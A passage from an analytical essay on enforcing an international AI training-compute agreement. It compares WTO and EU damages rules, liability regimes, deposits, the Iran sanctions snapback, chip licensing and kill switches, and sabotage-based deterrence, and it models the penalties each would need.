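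Davey (2009), in *Compliance Problems in WTO Dispute Settlement*, would start counting harm when the ruling is adopted, when the panel is created or even earlier. He would also increase sanctions over time, as the European Communities did in the dispute over American export tax breaks, when they set duties at 5 per cent and added a percentage point every month. A state that complied within the grace period would owe nothing. Davey recognises this as a weakness, because a safeguard or an anti-dumping duty may have served its purpose by the end of that period. For those measures, he thinks only reparations for the lost trade would work, but he expects WTO members to find them too drastic.

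The case for retrospective countermeasures against export subsidies is also strong. The subsidies agreement already allows "appropriate" countermeasures, which need not equal the complainant's injury. In 2003, arbitrators in Brazil's dispute with Canada over loans to buyers of regional jets started from the amount of the subsidy and added a fifth, because Canada had said it would not withdraw the loans. Brazil never used the authorisation. But a government that withdraws its subsidy faces no countermeasures. Even full repayment, which the panel required in the Australian leather case, doesn't bring back the customers a foreign competitor has lost. A retrospective countermeasure would be calculated from the day the subsidy was paid and would still apply after it was repaid. If the aim was deterrence, the size of the countermeasure should reflect what the violator gained. *Remedies in the WTO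 Dispute Settlement System and Developing Country Interests* describes this as the natural measure from an economic point of view.

| Proposal | Harm counts from | Who pays | Does compliance cancel the debt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 2003 | The measure, the request for consultations or the creation of the panel | Any losing member | Only if immediate |
| Mexico, 2007 | Adoption of the ruling | Any losing member | Yes, by the end of the grace period |
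| Least developed countries, 2002 | Adoption of the measure | Any losing member except themselves | Apparently, by the end of the grace period |
| African Group, 2003 | Adoption of the measure | A developed country that loses to a developing one | No |
| Bronckers and van den Broek | The end of the grace period or earlier | Any losing member | Yes, by the end of the grace period |
| Davey, general rule | The ruling, the creation of the panel or earlier | Any losing member | Yes, by the end of the grace period |
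| Davey, safeguards and anti-dumping duties | The start of the measure | The member that imposed it | No |
| Retrospective countermeasures against export subsidies | Payment of the subsidy | The subsidising government | No |

### Why it matters whether compliance cancels the debt

Suppose A lets a company sell an unsafe AI service that costs B $50 million a month, and the case takes the average time. A orders the service off the market in month 39, on the last day of its grace period. A would owe B $1.95 billion under the African Group's rule but nothing under Davey's general rule, as is the case today.

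If A missed the deadline, Davey's rule could add at least the $550 million of harm since the ruling, or $1.7 billion if harm counted from the creation of the panel. This would put heavy pressure on A to stop by month 39, but none to stop in month 3. Brewster points out that such damages affect only a state that might otherwise defy the ruling, not one that already plans to comply at the end.

If compliance didn't cancel the debt, every extra month would cost A another $50 million, so A would have a reason to stop early or settle, unless its government expected a successor to pay. Even so, Brewster reports that nearly all trade scholars want to keep the condition. Because retaliation creates new trade barriers, they think it is justified only while the respondent refuses to comply. Payment in money would meet this objection because it wouldn't create new barriers.

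### The defence of the present rule

Zimmermann (2012), in *The Neglected Link Between the Legal Nature of WTO Rules*, argues that retrospective remedies could do more harm than good. Many WTO disputes are honest disagreements over complicated or vague rules. Panels judge what a measure does, not what the government intended, so a government can break the rules without meaning to. By contrast, the International Monetary Fund's rule against currency manipulation depends on the government's purpose. Zimmermann also draws on economists' argument that a government fighting a test case helps everyone by clarifying the rules and should not be punished for it.

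A state that trained a model with a hundred times the permitted computing power could hardly claim an honest disagreement. But a state could also breach a compute cap without intending to, by miscounting or because the treaty didn't explain how to count training spread over several models. The parties could allow for this by reserving damages for serious breaches. In the EU, people who sue a government for loss caused by a breach of EU law must likewise show that the breach was "sufficiently serious", and judges consider how clear the rule was and whether the government broke it deliberately. An AI agreement would also have less need for test cases if states could ask for a ruling before they started training.

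Damages could also discourage lawful policies. Brewster worries most about developing countries, which might give up a new policy that was probably legal because they couldn't afford to lose the case. The same could happen with AI. Suppose a lawful medical AI project is worth $1 billion to a government, which sees a 5 per cent chance that a tribunal will wrongly condemn it. If damages would be $30 billion, the expected loss is $1.5 billion, and the government cancels the project. Some caution just below a dangerous limit is useful, and a project using a tenth of the permitted computing power should be safe from a wrongful ruling. But the larger the award needed to deter a race, the further below the limit governments will be discouraged from lawful projects.

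Zimmermann's concern for poor members rests on the assumption that they commit more honest breaches because they have fewer trade lawyers. Davey found that in the WTO's first decade, developing countries complied on time in more than 80 per cent of the cases they lost, while the United States, the European Union, Canada, Japan and Australia did so in 50 per cent. These figures measure compliance after a loss, not how often members break the rules by mistake. Still, the poorest members themselves asked for retrospective damages, with an exemption. The concern hardly applies to a deliberate race to a decisive AI capability, since a state that could afford such a race would not be poor.

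Zimmermann gives most weight to a different benefit, that a low cost of breach encourages governments to make ambitious promises. They can't foresee every economic or political change at home, so they might not agree to lower tariffs if a later breach would be very expensive. Trachtman (2005), in *Ubi Remedium, Ibi Ius at the WTO*, also likes the idea of letting states buy their way out of some trade obligations. He contrasts trade law with the bans on genocide and torture, which demand compliance at any cost.

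A ban on dangerous training runs is closer to those bans than to a tariff ceiling, so letting states break it with little penalty would defeat its purpose. But Zimmermann's point about joining applies just as strongly. The United States or China might refuse to sign an agreement that exposed it to unlimited damages, and then B would have no cap to enforce. This is the best argument for the present rule, because it holds even if A would break the agreement deliberately. Limiting large awards to deliberate breaches would make joining less frightening for a state that intended to comply, though such a state would still have to trust the tribunal to judge its intentions.

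### How the European Union punishes past breaches

Under EU law, if a member state fails to carry out a Court of Justice ruling against it, the European Commission can take it back to court. The Court can then impose a lump sum for the noncompliance so far, a periodic penalty that runs until the state complies, or both in the same judgment.

The court first imposed a lump sum and a periodic penalty together in July 2005. It had ruled in 1991 that France was failing to enforce rules against catching undersized fish, and inspectors were still finding such fish on sale years later. The Commission asked only for a periodic penalty. The court set one of about €57.8 million for every further six months of non-compliance and added a lump sum of €20 million. France paid the lump sum and one six-month penalty. It challenged the demand for the penalty in court but lost in 2011.

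In June 2024, the court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million plus €1 million a day for not carrying out a December 2020 ruling on its treatment of asylum seekers. Hungary didn't pay the lump sum on time, and in September 2024 the Commission said it would deduct the money from EU funds due to Hungary.

A state that complies late may still have to pay the lump sum. In 2008, the court ordered France to pay €10 million for its delay in adopting rules on genetically modified organisms, even though France had adopted them before the judgment. Most WTO proposals don't include a payment that is still owed after compliance.

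But its lump sums count only from the first judgment, so the state pays nothing for what it did before then. They have also been much lower per day than the penalties for continuing the breach.

| Case | Days between the two judgments | Lump sum per day of that period | Penalty per further day |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2005 | about 5,145 | about €3,900 | €316,500 |
| Hungary, 2024 | about 1,274 | about €157,000 | €1 million |

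A state that expected these rates could still gain from delay. If A and B copied the EU system, A would owe nothing for the first 28 months of an average case. B might not receive the money, since EU fines go into the common budget. The Commission can collect from an unwilling government because it already holds funds for that government. A tribunal for AI disputes would need control of money or other assets before the breach.

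### Liability for AI accidents

Injured people could also sue the company that built an AI system. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that ordinary damages would not make developers careful enough. After a very large disaster, the developer couldn't pay, and there might be no working court to order payment. He therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages for near misses, meaning smaller accidents in which the developer had also risked something far worse.

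To see how this works, let D be the cost of a disaster for which no court could collect damages, and p<sub>D</sub> its probability. Let p<sub>A</sub> be the probability that the same conduct causes a smaller accident that does reach a court. The developer bears the full expected cost of the disaster if punitive damages for each accident are

p<sub>D</sub>D/p<sub>A</sub>

Suppose a project has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. It also has a one-in-20 chance of causing an accident that costs $200 million. Punitive damages would have to be $20 billion, on top of the $200 million in ordinary damages.

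The method needs estimates of both probabilities, and experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI disaster. It also works only if small accidents tend to come before large ones and the victims of the small ones find out who caused them. If a system behaved well until it was powerful enough to cause a disaster, courts would have no earlier accident to punish.

Few developers could easily pay $20 billion, so Weil would also require them to carry liability insurance. In the example, the insurer's expected payout would be 5 per cent of $20.2 billion, so it would have to charge a premium of at least $1.01 billion. The developer would pay for the risk before the project started, and could lower its premium by making the project safer. But insurers would need enough capital to cover such claims and enough evidence to price them, and some American states forbid insurance against punitive damages.

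These measures would be hard to apply to a secret government laboratory. Governments can often claim immunity in foreign courts, and no insurance regulator can force State A to buy a policy, so the agreement would have to make the state itself liable.

Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches a space object, or from whose territory someone else launches one, must pay for damage the object causes on the ground, even if the state was not at fault. The injured state claims through diplomatic channels. If the two governments haven't settled after a year, either can require a claims commission to be set up, but its award is binding only if both have agreed to be bound.

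The best-known claim is Canada's against the Soviet Union, whose satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in January 1978. Canada asked for about C$6 million of the roughly C$14 million it had spent on the search and clean-up. The Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay C$3 million.

A similar rule for AI would make A liable for damage in B caused by any system trained on A's territory. B would not have to prove a breach of the cap, but it would still have to prove where the system came from. Canada could identify pieces of a Soviet reactor, but B might struggle to show that a cyberattack used a model from A, especially if the attacker had modified the model.

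### What damages cannot reach

Steven Shavell, a legal economist at Harvard, explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a party that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. The party compares the cost of a precaution with the money it could lose in damages, which can't be more than it owns.

Suppose a developer can spend $50 million on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The precaution prevents an expected loss of $100 million, so society should want the developer to take it. But if the developer has only $2 billion in assets, the precaution reduces its own expected loss by $20 million, and it saves money by skipping the precaution. Raising the damages to $100 billion would not change this incentive, because the developer would still lose at most $2 billion.

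States have far more money than companies, so making A liable for harm its developers cause would help with accidents of this size. Liability would be no remedy for human extinction, because no claimant or court would remain. Permanent loss of control over an AI system could also leave no claimant or court, even if people survived.

Some losses also have no sensible price, such as the loss of a country's ability to defend itself. The EU Court avoids this problem because its lump sums are punishments and don't have to equal anyone's loss. An AI agreement could also set a penalty without pricing the harm, but A would still have to pay it.

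Limão and Saggi, in *Tariff Retaliation versus Financial Compensation in the Enforcement of International Trade Agreements*, find that fines compensate injured countries more efficiently than retaliatory tariffs. But if the violator pays only because of a threat of tariffs, the fines support no more cooperation than the tariffs would alone. Davey suggests making awards enforceable in national courts under the New York Convention, a treaty on foreign arbitration awards. Enforcing large awards against powerful states has proved difficult. In 2014, arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, who then spent more than a decade pursuing its assets around the world.

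States have paid very large sums for past harm, but usually from a weak position. Iraq paid about $52 billion for its 1990 invasion of Kuwait and made the last payment in 2022. After Iraq lost the war, the UN Security Council required it to pay from a share of its oil export revenue. A state that had won a decisive AI capability would be in a strong position.

### Which breaches damages could deter

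The sale of an unsafe AI service is the easiest of the three breaches to deter, because the company has customers and probably assets abroad, and B can estimate its losses. But damages equal to those losses may not deter A, because the service may earn A more than it costs B. The award would have to match A's gain from the first day of the breach and remain payable after A complies, with an extra amount to account for the chance that B never wins a case.

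Damages could also deter some breaches that are complete before the case begins. B can value the harm from an attack on its power grid, and a right to damages would let it claim for that harm, which the copied WTO rules do not. If A wanted normal relations with B and expected B to prove the attack, a large bill might outweigh the benefit of attacking. The harm from publishing a dangerous model's weights is harder to value because strangers cause it later, perhaps over many years. But A may gain little from publication, so even a modest expected bill could persuade it to keep the weights secret.

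A training run that might produce a decisive capability is different, because A would pay only if the run failed. Suppose again that success would be worth $1 trillion after two years, and that A discounts the future at 5 per cent a year. If the run fails, A must pay a penalty F in year 4, even if it has stopped by then. With a probability q of success, the penalty deters A if

(1 − q)Fe<sup>−4r</sup> ≥ q($1 trillion)e<sup>−2r</sup>

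where r is the discount rate.

| Chance of a decisive capability | Penalty for a failed run needed for deterrence |
|---|---|
| 5% | $58 billion |
| 20% | $276 billion |
| 50% | $1.1 trillion |
| 90% | $9.9 trillion |

In this situation, late retaliation that A could cancel by complying did not deter A, so a debt that A still owes after complying is an improvement. At a 5 per cent chance of success, the penalty is close to what Iraq paid, though Iraq took decades to pay it. If A thought there was only an even chance of having to pay after a failure, the penalty would have to double.

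The penalty would also have to be punitive, because a failed run may have done B almost no harm, and ordinary damages would then be tiny. B would be asking A for $58 billion over such a run, and A would have to expect to pay. When A's leaders think they will probably succeed, the penalty needed is larger than any state is likely to accept in a treaty or pay afterwards.

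## Penalties arranged before any breach

State A might refuse to pay a penalty after a failed training run, and no tribunal could collect one if the run had succeeded. The parties could arrange penalties earlier, while both still want the agreement, by handing over money in advance, agreeing that sanctions will return after a breach, or using AI chips that work only with permission. After detecting a breach, State B could then penalize A without first having to win a case.

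| Arrangement | What sets it off | Who decides | Time until it takes effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | A finding of breach | The holder of the money or its inspectors | Days | A may want the prize more than the money |
| Automatic return of sanctions | A complaint | The complaining state | 30 days in Iran's case | Other states may not apply the sanctions |
| Import ban on uncertified countries | Loss of the certificate | The certifying body | Depends on that body | Doesn't cover military projects |
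| Expiring chip licences | Refusal to renew | Whoever issues the licences | Until the current licence runs out | Older or secretly made chips need no licence |
| Limits built into chips | An attempt to exceed the limit | Nobody | None | Tampering |
| Sabotage or attack | Suspicion of a dangerous project | The attacking state | As long as the operation takes | War, possibly over a mistake |

### Deposits and bonds

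*Providing Public Goods in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2009) describes a deposit scheme for groups in which no authority can enforce promises. Each participant first pays a deposit to a neutral body and gets it back only after doing what it promised. If anyone fails to pay, the others get a refund and the scheme doesn't begin, so no state risks committing alone. Once everyone has paid, any participant whose deposit is larger than its gain from cheating does best by keeping its promise. The neutral body doesn't need the power to collect a penalty from a participant that breaks its promise, because it already holds the deposit.

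Limão and Saggi studied a similar device for trade disputes. Unlike the fines they examined, a bond held by a third party doesn't need a threat of tariffs behind it, so it could help countries too small to make such a threat.

The earlier example of a $1 trillion prize after two years shows how much A would have to deposit. Suppose the deposit D earns interest at A's discount rate r, and A loses the interest along with it. The cost in today's money is then D, whenever the forfeiture happens. With a probability q of success, and if A loses the money whether or not the run succeeds, the deposit deters A if

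D ≥ q($1 trillion)e<sup>−2r</sup>

But a state with a decisive AI capability might force the holder to give the money back. A would then lose it only after a failure, and the condition becomes

(1 − q)D ≥ q($1 trillion)e<sup>−2r</sup>

| Chance of a decisive capability | Deposit needed if A loses it either way | Deposit needed if A recovers it by winning |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $45 billion | $48 billion |
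| 20% | $181 billion | $226 billion |
| 50% | $452 billion | $905 billion |
| 90% | $814 billion | $8.1 trillion |

These figures use a discount rate of 5 per cent and assume that B is certain to detect the run. If A expected a 50 per cent chance of detection, all the figures would double.

A large state could afford the smaller deposits. If the money earned one percentage point less than A paid to borrow, a deposit of $45 billion would cost an honest A $450 million a year, and one of $452 billion would cost it $4.5 billion. No state could afford the largest deposits. China has the world's biggest foreign exchange reserves, at a little over $3 trillion, and deterring leaders who thought the prize was worth $10 trillion would take a deposit ten times as large as the table shows. No deposit would deter leaders who thought their country's survival depended on winning.

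After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. Russia continued the war, which shows that a state can carry on after such a loss. But Russia probably hadn't expected to lose access to so much money, so a deposit it knew it could lose might still have deterred it.

A would have no financial reason to stop the run once it had lost the deposit. The holder could instead return the money if A stopped within, say, ten days and let inspectors confirm it. The deposit could still deter A, because a run abandoned after a few weeks would be worth much less to it than a finished one. The holder could also take the money in instalments, but at each date the amount still at risk would have to exceed what A expected to gain by finishing, which rises as the run nears its end.

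A and B would also have to agree on who holds the money. China would be very unlikely to leave hundreds of billions of dollars where the United States could freeze them, and a small neutral country would come under pressure from both. The deposit could instead be computers. As an option that they leave out of their draft, Scher and colleagues mention moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. A would then lose machines it needed for the run, as well as the money it had spent on them.

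### Iran and the automatic return of sanctions

The best-known sanctions arranged in advance come from the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other countries: China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran in Resolution 2231. The resolution contained a way to bring them back, which diplomats called the "snapback".

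What's In Blue's *Iran* (2025), a briefing on the Security Council, explains the steps. A participant that accused Iran of "significant non-performance" could first take the matter to the deal's own dispute procedure, which allowed up to 35 days to resolve it. The participant could then notify the Security Council, which started a 30-day period. If no member proposed a resolution within ten days to keep the sanctions lifted, the Council's president had to propose one and put it to a vote. If the resolution failed, the old sanctions returned at the end of the 30 days.

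Because the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning. Any permanent member that wanted them back could veto the resolution to keep them lifted. The procedure works like reverse consensus at the WTO, but the accuser doesn't have to win a ruling first. The British representative told the Council that a participant only had to notify it of an issue the participant believed was significant non-performance, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.

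France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent their notification on 28 August 2025, citing a stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. On 19 September, the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes, with nine against and two abstentions. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got only four votes. Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025) reported that the sanctions would return at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September, in line with the 30-day timetable.

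But the three governments had waited a long time to use it. The UN Secretary-General's *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) cites the IAEA's finding that Iran stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments in February 2021. The sanctions returned more than four and a half years later, longer than the 40 months a fully contested WTO case should take. The Europeans had begun the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 but suspended it. The United States tried to trigger the snapback that August, but most Council members rejected the attempt because the United States had left the deal in 2018. The Europeans' right to use the mechanism was due to end on 18 October 2025, and they wanted to finish before Russia took over the Council's presidency that month.

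Even with a quick procedure, B might hold off for years because it hopes to negotiate or fears that A will leave the agreement.

#### The dispute over validity

Iran, Russia and China called the snapback invalid. According to the Secretary-General's report, they argued that the European governments had broken their own promises under the deal and never completed its dispute procedure. They also said Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October, ending the Council's involvement. The Europeans replied that they had activated the dispute procedure in January 2020, as the deal's coordinator had confirmed at the time, and had followed the resolution "to the letter".

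In June 2026, the Security Council's permanent members were still divided over whether the sanctions were in force, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. The UN Secretariat had restored the sanctions list, but the American representative complained that two members were blocking the sanctions committee's regular report.

The committee was also supposed to have a panel of experts to investigate violations, but the Council never approved the members the Secretary-General proposed. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate by a year (AP, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). Eight days earlier, the IAEA's board had voted to refer Iran to the Security Council (Massoud, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*,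 2026).

The negotiators of 2015 protected the return of the sanctions from a veto, but a veto could still block the appointment of the people who would monitor the sanctions. The WTO's rule on appointing appeal judges also allows a veto. If A and B wanted automatic sanctions, they would also have to choose the monitors in advance and keep them in office until both sides agreed on replacements.

The case is weaker evidence about deterrence. Iran enriched uranium to 60 per cent while the snapback was available, but the United States had already reimposed its own severe sanctions in 2018, so Iran had less to lose from UN sanctions. Israel and the United States had also bombed its nuclear sites two months before the Europeans triggered the snapback.

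#### The snapback timetable in State A's case

If B complained on the first day of A's run and retaliation began 30 days later, the retaliation would have to cost A about $249 billion a year to deter it from taking an even chance at the $1 trillion prize. Immediate retaliation would have to cost A $238 billion a year, so the 30-day wait weakens deterrence very little. If the 35-day dispute procedure came first, the required cost would rise to $262 billion a year. B would still need many other countries to join in.

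The same clock could determine when B is released from its own cap on training. At the start of Gan's modelled pause, B could spare 5.1 months, more than enough for the full 65 days. After a year of compliance, it could spare only 1.7 months, so the parties would have to drop the dispute procedure. After 18 months, even the 30-day clock would be too slow.

### Trade only with certified countries

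Another approach makes access to trade depend on compliance from the start. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries, not companies or individual AI projects. A country would get a certificate if its regulators enforced agreed minimum standards. Other countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The design borrows from the regulation of aviation, shipping and money laundering.

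If A lost its certificate, laws its trading partners had already passed would impose the bans. B would not have to ask permission to retaliate or prove how much trade it had lost. The delay would depend on how fast the organisation withdrew the certificate, and A would try to slow that decision as WTO respondents slow panels.

To keep countries from ignoring the bans, Trager and colleagues also suggest that, after some lead time, a country could get a certificate only if its own law included them. Countries normally have to act together to punish anyone, but under this rule they would have to act together to avoid punishing A. Russia and China would have faced a harder choice over Iran if ignoring the sanctions had meant losing their own access to other markets. But if A's economy were large enough, its partners might prefer to give up their certificates and keep trading with A.

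The proposal covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues exclude systems built under a government's direct authority for military or other sensitive purposes, because they expect arms control to be slower and harder. The proposal would therefore be much better suited to the company in A that sells an unsafe service than to a secret government laboratory.

### Denying chips before the capability exists

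A ban on A's AI products reduces A's income only once it has something to sell. A general tariff can start earlier, but it makes the training run more expensive without slowing it. Restricting chips can slow the run because A needs them until the run is finished.

Suppose A needs 24 months for its run, progresses in proportion to the number of chips it has, and cannot replace any it loses. In month 3, the other parties switch off or seize some of its chips.

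| Share of A's chips lost in month 3 | Month in which the run ends |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| One third | 35 |
| Half | 45 |
| Nine tenths | 213 |

If A lost half its chips, it would still be training in month 40, when B could first retaliate under WTO time limits. A tariff that began in month 3 would leave the training run on course to finish in month 24. If the parties waited until month 25 to take the chips, A would already have the model. A would still need hardware to run it, but probably much less than it had needed for training, and the model might help A design or steal more hardware.

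The table leaves out improvements in algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, better algorithms could make up for the loss of half the chips in about seven and a half months, and for the loss of nine tenths in a little over two years. For this reason, the draft agreement also bans research into more efficient training methods. That ban would be harder to check than a ban on large data centres, because a few researchers with ordinary computers could break it.

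#### Sales and licences

The simplest way to deny chips is to stop selling them. Under Article VI of the draft, parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to countries outside the agreement. The Executive Council could also limit total annual chip production, so that no state could stockpile enough chips for a quick breakout. The supply chain depends on a few companies. Scher and colleagues report that Taiwan's TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and that ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines used to produce them. But they also point out that China is developing its own supply chain. An export ban also would not affect chips that A already owns.

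Licences could deal with those chips. In one design, a chip needs a digital licence to keep working, which covers a limited time or number of operations. If licences lasted 30 days and B had to approve every renewal, A could keep training for at most 30 days after B refused. B would not need to send anyone to the data centre or get a third country to impose sanctions.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, compare such measures to taxes that an employer withholds from wages. Fining a data centre after it breaks the rules is more like collecting back taxes from someone who may have spent the money. They propose combining licences with limits on how chips connect to one another, a register of all powerful chips and checks on who buys them. They acknowledge that some of these mechanisms are not ready, especially those that require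 hardware changes.

Article VII of the draft agreement also requires that, if the technical body cannot tell whether a group of chips is doing forbidden work, the chips be turned off until it can. A would be paying for idle computers, so it would have a reason to help inspectors quickly.

### Chips that enforce the limit themselves

*Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small security processor fitted to each AI chip. The processor could report what the chip had been doing, or block work that broke agreed rules. If it blocked the work, no government would have to decide to punish A, because the chips would not carry out the run.

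The arrangement depends on rivals trusting the processor. China and the United States might each suspect the other's design of containing a hidden switch. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two sides develop a new design together, justifying every choice to each other. Alternatively, each chip could contain two security processors, one from each side, and shut down if their outputs didn't match. Using two processors might double the cost of the security parts, but Aarne and Petrie think the total could stay small compared with the price of the AI chip.

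A could try to tamper with the chips, make other chips in secret or collect older ones that lack the processor. To catch a corrupted production line, Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of perhaps one device in 1,000 in detail. A batch of 1,000 corrupted chips would then have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one tested device. A batch of 100 would have only about a 10 per cent chance, but 100 chips are too few for frontier training. Copying a finished model out of the protected system is easier, since an attacker may need to break into just one device. The hardware would therefore protect better against a large illegal training run than against the theft of a legally trained model.

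The parties could also install switches that turn off chips already in use. Scher and colleagues mention mutual kill switches, which would let American and Chinese officials each permanently shut down the other's large chip clusters, as a way to discourage a state from leaving the agreement. The draft itself has a milder rule, under which a departing state must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, remove its AI chips from its territory or make them permanently inoperable. Without a rule like this, A could avoid every penalty for breach by withdrawing before it started training. But the rule still relies on A's cooperation, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions failed to stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

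Finke thinks an agreement would be easier to sustain if its members held the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, but he assumes in his analysis that they don't. No such system exists, and building one would mean replacing or modifying most of the world's AI chips.

### Force without a ruling

If A had enough uncontrolled chips, B might have to stop the run by attacking it. Article XII of the draft agreement would permit this in advance by letting a party take "Protective Actions" if it had credible evidence that any state or group was developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or was about to. These actions could include cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying data centres by military force. Parties could also take them against states that never joined.

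The attacking state decides for itself whether the evidence is good enough. It should normally try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A race to superintelligence would nearly always count as one. The attacking state must publish its reasons, name its targets and say what would make it stop. The other parties agree not to retaliate for a measured action. The Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards, though the United States or China could again veto a finding against itself.

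Scher and colleagues base the article on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack. International lawyers disagree about how early a state may strike to prevent one. Parties to the agreement would at least have consented to the rule, but a state that had not joined could treat an attack as an act of war.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence without a treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect a state that sees a rival close to AI dominance to sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks on training runs and escalating as far as missile strikes on data centres. If every major power expects this, none gains by racing. They call the situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already roughly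 describes relations between the great powers. To make it more stable, they recommend that states agree on the steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and make projects easier for rivals to observe.

Unlike the money penalties, B's threat to sabotage A's project could stop A before it wins, even if A would pay any price to win. B also needs no permission, so the only delay is the time it takes to find and damage the project.

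Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation objected to the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, whereas under this strategy a state would attack first, over something its rival might do later. David Abecassis, who later worked on the draft agreement with Scher, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence also needs a clearer trigger. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but B may not be able to tell whether A's newest model is a few months from dominance or just slightly better than the last one. B may act too late if it waits until it is certain, but if it strikes early, A may not know which line A has crossed.

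Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AI race. They think it is especially likely if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. A threat meant to discourage racing could therefore start such a war.

After the attacks on Iran in June 2025, its parliament suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors lost access to the country's nuclear sites. More than a year later, the IAEA still could not verify what had happened to about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. If B bombed A's largest data centre, it might likewise destroy the chips it knew about but lose track of the remaining hardware and the copied models, whose weights are much easier to hide than uranium.

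### How much evidence each response needs

A faster response leaves less time to discover a mistake. Suppose monitors watch 500 data centres, and each centre has a one-in-1,000 chance of setting off a false alarm in any month. That would produce six false alarms a year on average. At that rate, an automatic pause of a few days would be tolerable, but an automatic loss of $452 billion or an automatic air strike would not.

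Under the error-cost rule for interim orders, a short pause can be justified at a much lower probability of breach than a military strike. Suppose a breach would cost B $1 trillion, and a pause would cost an innocent A $1 billion. The pause is worthwhile if the probability of a breach is at least 0.1 per cent, unless the agreement sets a higher minimum. A strike risks war even if A is guilty, so B has to count the expected damage in full. If the expected damage from the strike and any war were $150 billion, B would need a probability of at least 15 per cent, or 30 per cent if the strike had only an even chance of stopping the run.

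Chips could therefore pause automatically after an alarm, since the others can switch them back on. The holder of a deposit should wait until inspectors have visited the site, which they could do within days. The pause would already have stopped the run, so waiting would do B very little harm. An attack has no such safeguard, because B cannot undo it after learning that it was a mistake.

The most reliable arrangements also require the largest concessions from powerful states. In 2015, the permanent members of the Security Council gave up their vetoes over sanctions on Iran, but not over sanctions on themselves. An AI agreement would require the United States and China to accept the same rule for their own breaches. Kill switches would require an even larger concession, since each government would have to let its main rival shut down computers that its companies, hospitals and perhaps its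 army relied on. A hacker who got control of the switches could do the same damage. States can threaten sabotage without the target's consent, but only if they have the spies, hackers or missiles to carry it out.
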